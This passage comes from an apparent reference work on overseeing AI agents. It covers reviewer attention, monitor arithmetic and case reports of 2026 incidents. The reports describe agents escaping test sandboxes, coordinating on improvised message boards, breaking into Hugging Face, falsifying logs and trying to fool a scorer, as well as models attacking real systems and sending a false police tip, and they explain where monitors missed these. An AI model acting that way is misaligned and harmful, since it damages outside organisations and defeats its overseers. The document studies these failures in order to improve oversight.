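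Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to an impossible workload. Such shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype, but tests that passed misled Dissanayake's participants, and a process that looked sensible misled Grunde-McLaughlin's. A permanent team should decide which shortcuts it allows, and for what, instead of leaving each reviewer to find their own.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their job, the tutors read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students of a statistics course, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. There were 2,493 interactions in all. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

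The tutors found the workload tolerable but disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their comments changed anything. In week nine the researchers gave them a new interface. Tutors liked its filter for choosing which chats to read and its page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They still doubted whether their work mattered, with some reason, since the researchers used their comments to change the assistant only once.

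The tutors also had no agreed standard. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide how the assistant should behave. The shop would have the same problem if one reviewer thought four payments for an armchair that really was broken were harmless and another reported them.

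For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran design workshops with 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless.

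Afterwards the participants designed the interface they would have wanted. All four groups found ways to sort or group the answers so that reviewers could focus on the important ones. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision on each answer because it drew people back into marking, and one separated finding errors from fixing them, which fits what Beck and colleagues found. Some participants wanted an AI with a human-like character to talk to. The researchers caution that this could make reviewers more biased, though it could also make the work more pleasant.

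### Attention, usefulness and blame

People watching for a signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they watch. Psychologists call the decline over time the vigilance decrement, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes both effects as well documented. Each harmless transcript also gives reviewers evidence that the next one will be harmless, so careful reading seems less and less worthwhile. A regular AI user told Dissanayake's team, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

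A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake's participants fixed 50% of silent defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but 9% when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

An accurate system also leaves its reviewers with little to contribute, so they lose practice and may stop seeing the point of the job. Better models will make this worse unless reviewers have other work, such as investigating the causes of errors or designing tests. Staffing records can show how boredom affects burnout and turnover, but boredom can also affect how many errors the remaining reviewers catch.

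Reviewers also face blame, which weighs most on the powerless overseers Gaube and colleagues warned about. One grader in the 2025 workshops felt this after a single session, saying that somebody had to be responsible for a mark and that it couldn't be the AI. With 15 seconds per answer, that grader could not have prevented most errors. In a permanent job, a reviewer in this position might protect herself by escalating everything, which overloads the people above her, or might approve quickly and hope nothing goes wrong. She needs more time per case or the authority to stop the agent, because more training would not fix either problem.

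### Ten bad transcripts in a million

Suppose an organisation produces a million transcripts a day and 10 of them are bad. A monitor with 90% recall catches nine. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, reviewers receive about 1,000 false alarms as well. Reading all 1,009 flags at five minutes each takes about 84 hours a day, or 14 people reading for six hours every day, including weekends. Each reviewer would see about two real problems every three days.

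Reviewers also have to recognise a bad transcript when they open it. If a monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and reviewers recognise half of those, roughly the rate Dissanayake's participants achieved in their second round, the organisation catches 45% of its problems.

Reading a random tenth of the flags reduces the work to about eight hours, but the sample contains on average only 0.9 of the nine real cases, and on roughly two days in five it contains none. Sampling is more useful for estimating the monitor's precision than for catching real cases. Reading a random 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts would take another 83 hours and have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the one bad transcript that the monitor missed.

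Ranking flags by severity lets reviewers spend their time where the harm would be greatest. If seven of the nine real cases are among the top 200 flags, reviewers can reach them in 17 hours. But some serious cases look minor. The armchair case consisted of four $160 refunds, each of which would rank near the bottom of any list sorted by amount. Reviewers should therefore also read a few low-ranked flags at random.

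The amount of human review needed depends heavily on how well cases are ranked for checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system was better at indicating which of its answers needed checking.

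A second automated stage can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous ones. When a slower model reconsidered the flagged actions, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct alarms.

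If those proportions carried over to the million transcripts, people would have about 55 flags to read, eight of them real, in under five hours. This is clearly the best trade-off of the three, although Anthropic's set of dangerous actions had only 52 examples. The monitor's misses are unlikely to be random. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A monitor with that weakness would repeat the mistake every day, and the team might learn of it only from a complaint or a later machine-aided search of old transcripts.

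| What people read each day | Transcripts | Hours | Bad ones among them | What they risk missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 1,009 | 84 | 9 | Cases they open but don't recognise |
| A random tenth of the flags | 101 | 8 | About 1 | Most of the bad cases |
| The 200 flags ranked most severe | 200 | 17 | 7, if the ranking is good | Serious cases that look minor |
| Flags that pass a second automated stage | About 55 | 5 | 8 | Whatever the second stage consistently misjudges |

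A second stage that reviews only the cases a monitor flags cannot find what the monitor missed. To catch those cases, the organisation needs another checker working alongside the monitor, preferably one that makes different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% would together miss 8% if their errors were independent.

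Anthropic's experiment suggests that human and automated errors may not be independent. The automated check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised its catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person given the same command and context as the automated check may well find the same cases hard. The human in the X-ray experiments added more by making a different kind of check, on whether the results made physical sense.

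### Approval, spot checks and later review

Many organisations still keep a person closely involved in the work of their AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Human review can prevent an action's harm only if people must approve the action first. Prior approval suits decisions that are few, large and hard to undo, but it fails when requests arrive so often that people approve them out of habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. Some rejections may be a matter of taste, but users who reject that many plans must be reading at least some of them. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

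In the shop, about 200 of the 10,000 weekly refunds exceed $200, so a clerk would have about 40 to approve each working day, which seems manageable. Asking the clerk to approve all 10,000 would leave less time for the 200 that matter. Approval also protects only against actions that reach the approver, and the armchair refund never did. The ledger rule is meant to catch refunds like that one, and it isn't affected by fatigue.

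Spot checks suit frequent, small actions that the organisation can reverse. They give an unbiased estimate of how often common errors occur, provided that software picks the cases at random. Reviewers who choose their own cases may drift towards easy ones. Some graders in the 2025 workshops looked for answers that were quick or fun to mark. Spot checks are likely to miss rare errors. If 20 refunds in 10,000 are bad, a clerk who reads 100 at random has about an 18% chance of finding any of them.

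Reviewing cases afterwards lets people skip most of them, take their time over the rest, and compare one with another. Four payments of $160 look suspicious only when someone sees them together. However, the review may come too late to undo a mistake. The shop may be able to reclaim a mistaken refund, but it can't unsend a message containing a customer's address. People who review cases afterwards also tend not to learn what came of their work, as the tutors found. Telling them what happened to each problem they reported would take little effort.

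### From short experiments to a permanent job

Review goes wrong in the same way in the laboratory and the workplace. In both, people accept an easier check, such as whether a test passes or a plan looks plausible, in place of the one they need. They also check more carefully when they think the stakes are high. The poor results are therefore unlikely to come only from bored volunteers.

The catch rates themselves are harder to transfer, because errors are usually frequent in experiments. A third of the tasks in Dissanayake's study contained a silent defect, and half of the answers in the test of Grunde-McLaughlin's new interface were wrong. In the million-transcript example, fewer than 1% of the flags are real problems. Permanent reviewers may do worse than the volunteers because they have less reason to expect an error. On the other hand, they know the product, are accountable for the result,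 and have months to improve. A session of an hour or two cannot show whether practice would help them more than boredom would hurt them.

The field studies lasted longer or drew on longer experience, but they did not measure what share of mistakes reviewers caught. Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded what developers said they did, and the study of the tutors recorded how the work felt to them. A tutor who found the chats tedious may still have caught every serious mistake in them.

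An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch bad output by planting known bad transcripts in the review queue, much as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. Suppose it plants five each working day for four weeks and reviewers catch 60 of the 100. Their true catch rate for such cases is probably between 50% and 70%. Reviewers will probably do worse on new kinds of failure, because the planted cases will resemble ones the organisation already knows about. But planting also makes bad transcripts more common, which may help reviewers stay alert, and it gives them feedback, which the tutors never had.

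## Case reports: how AI incidents were detected, escalated and stopped

Planted transcripts show whether reviewers notice a problem but not what their organisation does next, so accounts of real incidents are better evidence of that. In the best-documented incident, OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times in the weeks before the company's models broke into another company's systems, and each time testing continued or soon resumed.

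### From a warning in May to a disclosure in July

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. The testers had left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. They intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

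OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) summarises what followed. A technical report OpenAI published the same day gives the times of parts of the response to the nearest minute.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, where they also found a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

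On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route, and by that evening they had a new message board.

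Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own breach, so the companies learned they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

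Stopping everything took longer. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### Why three warnings were not enough

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the responders correctly identified its source but misjudged how much it mattered. ExploitGym has models attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour during the test probably looked normal. The strange part was that agents with separate tasks were working together. Security staff look for intruders, and it may have been nobody's job to check whether the agents were still following their instructions.

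An earlier episode supports this reading. From late May, OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Visits from OpenAI's network, apparently by a person, began on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. So someone at OpenAI had probably noticed agents coordinating in public six days before the on-call staff decided that the ExploitGym run could continue. OpenAI later said it had treated misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) largely as a research question. If researchers knew about the wiki while security staff handled the alert, neither group would have seen that the two incidents formed a pattern.

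The repair of 5 and 6 July had a different weakness, because staff rebuilt the service and then let the same kind of agents back onto it. As with the refund agent, rebuilding the environment does not stop an agent from looking for another way through. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the earlier message board was open, and its later review found that serious unauthorised communication had increased over one of the training runs. Before the restart, someone needed to ask what the agents would do when they found the old route closed.

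OpenAI had monitors that might have answered this. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. Manheim and Homewood multiply coverage, detection and remediation, and coverage here was zero, so the quality of the monitors made no difference. OpenAI had left the gap where it was most dangerous, in tests that encouraged attacks and ran with reduced safeguards. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

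### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued.

But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when its investigators had already used what they learned to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted to a known case ought to catch it. If the shop writes a rule against second refunds on one order, the rule will catch the armchair case every time but miss an agent that sends out vouchers instead.

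The estimate also lacks a count of false alarms. The July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 30,000 harmless runs, staff would have had to deal with 30 false pages as well as the true one. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops something, which did not happen on 27 June.

OpenAI could test all of this live by staging a harmless breach in a running evaluation, without warning the on-call staff, and timing how long it takes someone to stop the run. The company says it is adding automated probes to check that its controls work. Extending those probes to the on-call staff would give a more useful figure than "more than a day".

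### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI, which already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, is adding a procedure for misalignment, with severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond. The procedure will also specify who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

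OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stopped runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained more control over OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something, so a pause under the new rule should come within about an hour. On 19 July that would have been by about 13:03, 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

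The rule would also have changed the decision of 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe. The responders that day knew the alert was real but thought it harmless. Under the new rule, the run can continue only if the alert is false, so a real alert leads to a pause even if responders think it is probably harmless. This is a big improvement, but it depends entirely on how OpenAI rates its alerts.

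Every such rule causes some false stops, and OpenAI has given no figures for them. Suppose a company gets ten severe pages a week and nine are false. If responders clear six of the nine in time, they pause three runs unnecessarily. If each pause lasts four hours and each run uses 2,000 chips at $3 an hour per chip, that costs $72,000 a week, plus the cost of repeating any test that a pause spoiled. OpenAI's actual incident was far more disruptive, because the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

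The harder problem is that responders can't read the evidence in 30 minutes. Many of the transcripts in this incident ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Responders will have to rely on the passage that the monitor flagged and perhaps an AI summary. They may then pause nearly every time, which is safe but will annoy researchers with deadlines, or start accepting weak evidence that an alert is false.

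Managers could also reduce the number of pauses by classing fewer alerts as severe. A company should therefore record how many pauses were unnecessary and check a sample of the alerts rated just below severe. If every pause was justified, the threshold is probably too high.

### What the outside investigators found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, much faster than staff can raise a concern through several layers of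 management.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but a paper about ExploitGym led them to conclude that a scorer would check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

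The attack also faded for reasons that had little to do with oversight. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record, so that it showed one command while a different one ran. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, however, states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but neither document reconciles them. Storing transcripts where agents cannot edit them would not solve this problem, because the false entry would be preserved too.

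The investigators were not fully independent of OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company, which could also remove non-public information from their report. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts, and caught it making errors. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

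The original plan was for two days on site, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of nearly 1,200, which led them to revise their report significantly. A company that brings in outside investigators should expect to need more than one visit from them.

Most importantly, the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigation therefore confirms much of what the agents did, but the account of who noticed what in May, June and early July comes almost entirely from OpenAI, without independent confirmation.

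### A false tip in Philadelphia

On the evening of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the police web page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model had been making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

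The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. The police did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so this may have been luck. Anthropic included the case in its report of 9 October among several kinds of unintended action, such as working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. It judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

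According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Hoefer points out that the delay involved at least three periods. It helps to separate detection (from the event until someone first notices it), assessment (until the organisation understands what happened and how serious it is) and notification (until it tells those affected).

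Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. Assessment and notification together took the other nine, and the published dates do not show how long each took. Speeding up those two steps would therefore have removed little of the delay. Anthropic needed to notice sooner that its model was sending forms to real websites, which a simple check on outgoing submissions might have shown the same day.

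Nine days is still a long time to hold back a message that could have been two sentences long. Whatever the law required, Anthropic could have told the police on the first day that one of its models had probably sent them a false tip, and explained the cause later. Hugging Face did something similar when it published its notice of 16 July while still assessing the effects on customers.

### A fault in a product that customers used

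Both of these incidents happened during testing or internal work, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers a problem that reached customers. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude intermittently made its answers worse. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and then found the faults. This was not a control incident, because no agent breached its limits, but Anthropic still had to detect, assess and repair the faults.

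The lesson about escalation also applies here, although the first complaints Anthropic received were weak evidence, whereas OpenAI's responders underrated strong evidence on 27 June. Say the furniture shop normally gets 50 complaints a week about its refund agent. A single week with 60 is weak evidence of a problem, since chance alone would produce a week that bad about every 11 weeks. But four such weeks in a row make 240 complaints where the shop would expect 200, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in 300 four-week periods. Someone has to add up the weeks and have the authority to open an investigation based on the total.

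Instead of waiting a month, the shop could run the same set of test complaints through the live agent every morning and compare the results with the previous day's. This would reveal some faults before customers found them, although a small set could miss an intermittent fault.

The 30-minute rule works less well for a product that customers are using than for an evaluation, which can usually wait. The shop averages about 60 refunds an hour, so a four-hour false stop would leave its clerks with about 240 refunds, or 12 hours of work. The shop could manage that occasionally, but not every day. If quality drops, it would do better to undo recent changes or switch to an earlier version, and stop the agent completely only when it is doing harm.

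| Clock | Hugging Face breach | False police tip | Worse answers from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days from the first breach to OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 72 days | Users complained from early August |
| Assessment | 1 day from that alert, but about 8 weeks from the first warning in May | Part of the next 9 days | About 3 weeks before an investigation opened |
| Notification | Hugging Face the same day, the public a day later | Police by the end of those 9 days, the public 2 days later | Post-mortem after the repairs |

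OpenAI looks quick in the table if one counts from 19 July. Tom's Hardware counted from the weekend of the breach and found that OpenAI took ten days to name its models. Companies that report a response time should say which event they counted from.

### How a case becomes public

These cases were discovered in different ways. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack and disclosed it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki posts only after outside researchers reconstructed them from the site's edit history. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching stored transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). These accounts would not include an incident if nobody it harmed was paying attention and the company did not search for it.

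Successes are also missing from the published cases, because there is little reason to write a long report when a monitor flags an agent and someone stops it ten minutes later. The cases are therefore weighted towards slow responses, and nobody can use them to calculate how often oversight works.

Early accounts also change. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes how Hugging Face corrected its account of the attack's length and of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected which outside parties it had linked to the incident. Sources also differ on the date of OpenAI's customer enquiry, which is 16 July in Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and 17 July in OpenAI's technical report.

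The company at fault usually writes the fullest account, and it has reasons to be careful. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short update. Hoefer notes that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over the incident. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report of the same day it wrote "could have". The difference may be accidental, but it might matter to a court.

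Hindsight also makes the message board that a team saw in May look like an obvious warning, because everyone now knows what happened in July. To judge the team fairly, we would need to know how many other odd things it saw that spring that came to nothing. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for outside investigators to be able to scan training data for how often similar incidents occurred. Without such a count, it is unclear whether the May sighting was a rare signal that staff overlooked or one of many that looked just like it.

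## Searches of stored records for missed incidents

An organisation that keeps its transcripts can make such a count by searching them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts that summer to find out whether its Claude models had done anything similar. It found four incidents that nobody had noticed at the time, the oldest from January.

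### Three incidents in a day

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on Thursday 23 July and that staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents. On Monday they notified the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, except for one that they had still not reached when the report came out on 30 July.

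The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the exercises that went wrong, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, supplied by an outside company called Irregular, had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

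The search took a day, but some of the evidence had been in storage since April. Anthropic missed the incidents as they happened mainly because it did so little live monitoring. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample of one transcript in a hundred would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a sample of one in ten would still have been more likely than not to miss them all. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

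### Why the first search missed a fourth

In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR's outside review found a set that the July search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look.

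This incident should have been the easiest to detect. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and it tried to quit seven more times. In the same run, it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. A rule that alerts staff when an agent tries to quit and can't would have drawn attention to this run in January, without anyone having to recognise an attack.

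The July search failed because of incomplete coverage, meaning that it didn't include the right records. A search with low recall includes the right records but misses incidents in them. Suppose the furniture shop's engineer searches the agent's web chats for split refunds, but the agent also answers emails, which the shop stores elsewhere. Her search will find none of the email cases, however good it is. If she searches both the chats and the emails for the phrase "second refund", she has full coverage, but she will miss every case in which the agent wrote "partial payment" instead.

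Better search terms or a better model to read the records can raise recall, but coverage requires an inventory of every place that holds records and an independent count to check it against. The shop's payment ledger lists every refund the agent has paid, so if it shows 10,000 refunds in a week and only 9,400 have transcripts, the engineer knows that 600 transcripts are missing. An AI developer could compare its transcripts with its records of computing use in the same way. This seems worth doing, since investigators estimated that about 10% of agents' activity was missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

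### From 481 million transcripts to four incidents

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests what attackers could do with the models, as well as many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. An initial filter selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million selected transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. It found the four incidents again and no others as severe.

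A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 400 years of full-time work, so only software could read them all. Without the first stage, Claude would have had 52 times as much to read, but because of it Claude did not read the other 472 million transcripts. If an agent had damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems without leaving an outside address in its transcript, the first stage would probably have discarded the evidence.

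Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That rate makes break-ins sound much rarer than they were, because most of the transcripts presumably came from runs in which the model had nothing to attack and no way out of its environment. In the July search, where every run might have had internet access, the rate was one incident in 47,000 runs. Operators would most like to know how often an agent with internet access and a task it can't solve will break into something, but neither figure shows this. The count of four leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August from its own tests of Mythos 5.

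A search that finds nothing "as severe" can still miss less severe cases. One month after publishing the results of the wide search, Anthropic reported more unintended actions, including models running commands on someone else's server and bypassing limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was also among them. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs nearly three weeks after publishing the results of the wide search.

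The wide search may not have included that run, which would be a gap in coverage. Claude may have read the transcript and found nothing wrong, which would be a failure of recall. Or Claude may have noticed the false tip but rated it too minor to pass on, in which case the search worked as designed and the threshold was too high. A company that publishes the results of a search should therefore state how serious a case had to be before a person saw it.

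### Estimating what a search missed

Staff already knew about the four incidents, so they could partly test the wide search by checking whether it found them. It found all four, but the test was weak. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who created this search had just studied those cases.

More planted cases would give a better estimate. If staff hide 60 transcripts of staged break-ins in the store and the search finds 54, its recall for cases like those is probably between 80% and 95%. Staff should also check which stage missed the other six. If the first stage discarded five of them, better instructions for Claude won't help much.

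Planted cases only represent failures that somebody has thought of, so people should also read some of what the search rejected. But incidents are so rare that a simple random sample will almost never contain one. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million rejected transcripts and found no incidents, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, so up to 472,000 incidents could still have been missed.

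Sampling works much better for something more common, such as internet access, which is all the first stage had to recognise. Reviewers can check for it in a sample of the transcripts that stage rejected. If three out of 1,000 show internet access, then about 1.4 million of the rejected transcripts probably do, and the first stage's recall for internet access is at most 87%. With only three cases, the true total could be a fifth of 1.4 million or nearly three times as large, but the sample still measures the performance of the stage that rejected 98% of the records. Reviewers can also sample more heavily from risky categories, such as cybersecurity exercises that the model failed to solve.

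### What "tens of thousands" of incidents meant

Other counts from the same period were far higher. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure covered cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment, setting up a message board or trying to get round a monitor.

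The count included both successful and failed attempts, and most of the cases were not known to have caused harm outside the company. Some happened in real use, while others came from something like red-teaming, where testers were trying to make the model misbehave. Many of these test cases would therefore not be control incidents as this reference uses the term, and some of the failed attempts would be near-misses at most.

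Companies could easily reach a total of this size, because they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and a 2% rate over 500,000 runs would produce 10,000 cases. Mills cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not solve the task any other way. Anthropic's four incidents were successful break-ins at real organisations, so the two counts are compatible, and readers can infer little about one from the other. The larger count better shows how much material a company has to sort through before it can tell which cases matter.

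OpenAI's review of its logs took longer than Anthropic's first search. According to a Reuters report carried by CTech, OpenAI and outside experts went back through logs from earlier in the year to reconstruct what the company's agents had done. Reuters could not establish how many further incidents they had found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

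### Claude as a reader of Claude's transcripts

When a company uses its own model to look for that model's misconduct, the monitor and the model may share a blind spot. Anthropic's tests of its monitors on the incident transcripts suggest that this is a real problem. The offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 attack ran its first stage on Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning, which mentioned a simulation, and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

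In another experiment, researchers stopped the transcripts at key moments and asked nine Claude models whether the systems involved were real. In the two incidents where the original model had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 answered that the systems were real at most 22% of the time. So the monitor ran on one of the two models least likely to recognize that the systems were real. Mythos 5.1, a newer model, recognized this 65% of the time in one incident and 79% in the other.

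A monitor that doesn't see the model's reasoning can miss incidents. In the case of the unreleased research model, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A company would do better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and review anything that either pass flags. It could also show the monitor one result at a time. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the results in isolation were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the attack, when it had its own account of events to defend.

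The first stage of the wide search has an advantage here, because a check for web addresses flags them regardless of any argument in the transcript. For the second stage, a company could use another developer's model. An AI developer may hesitate to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the furniture shop could easily rent its monitor and its agent from different suppliers. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still make some of the same mistakes.

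People can make these mistakes too. In a July report, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. Anthropic withdrew this in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Staff had accepted the same explanation that later fooled the monitor, and they corrected the mistake after weeks of experiments. The objection is therefore strongest against a quick search that reports finding nothing. If a search does find an incident, anyone with access can check it, whichever model found it.

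### What the records must contain

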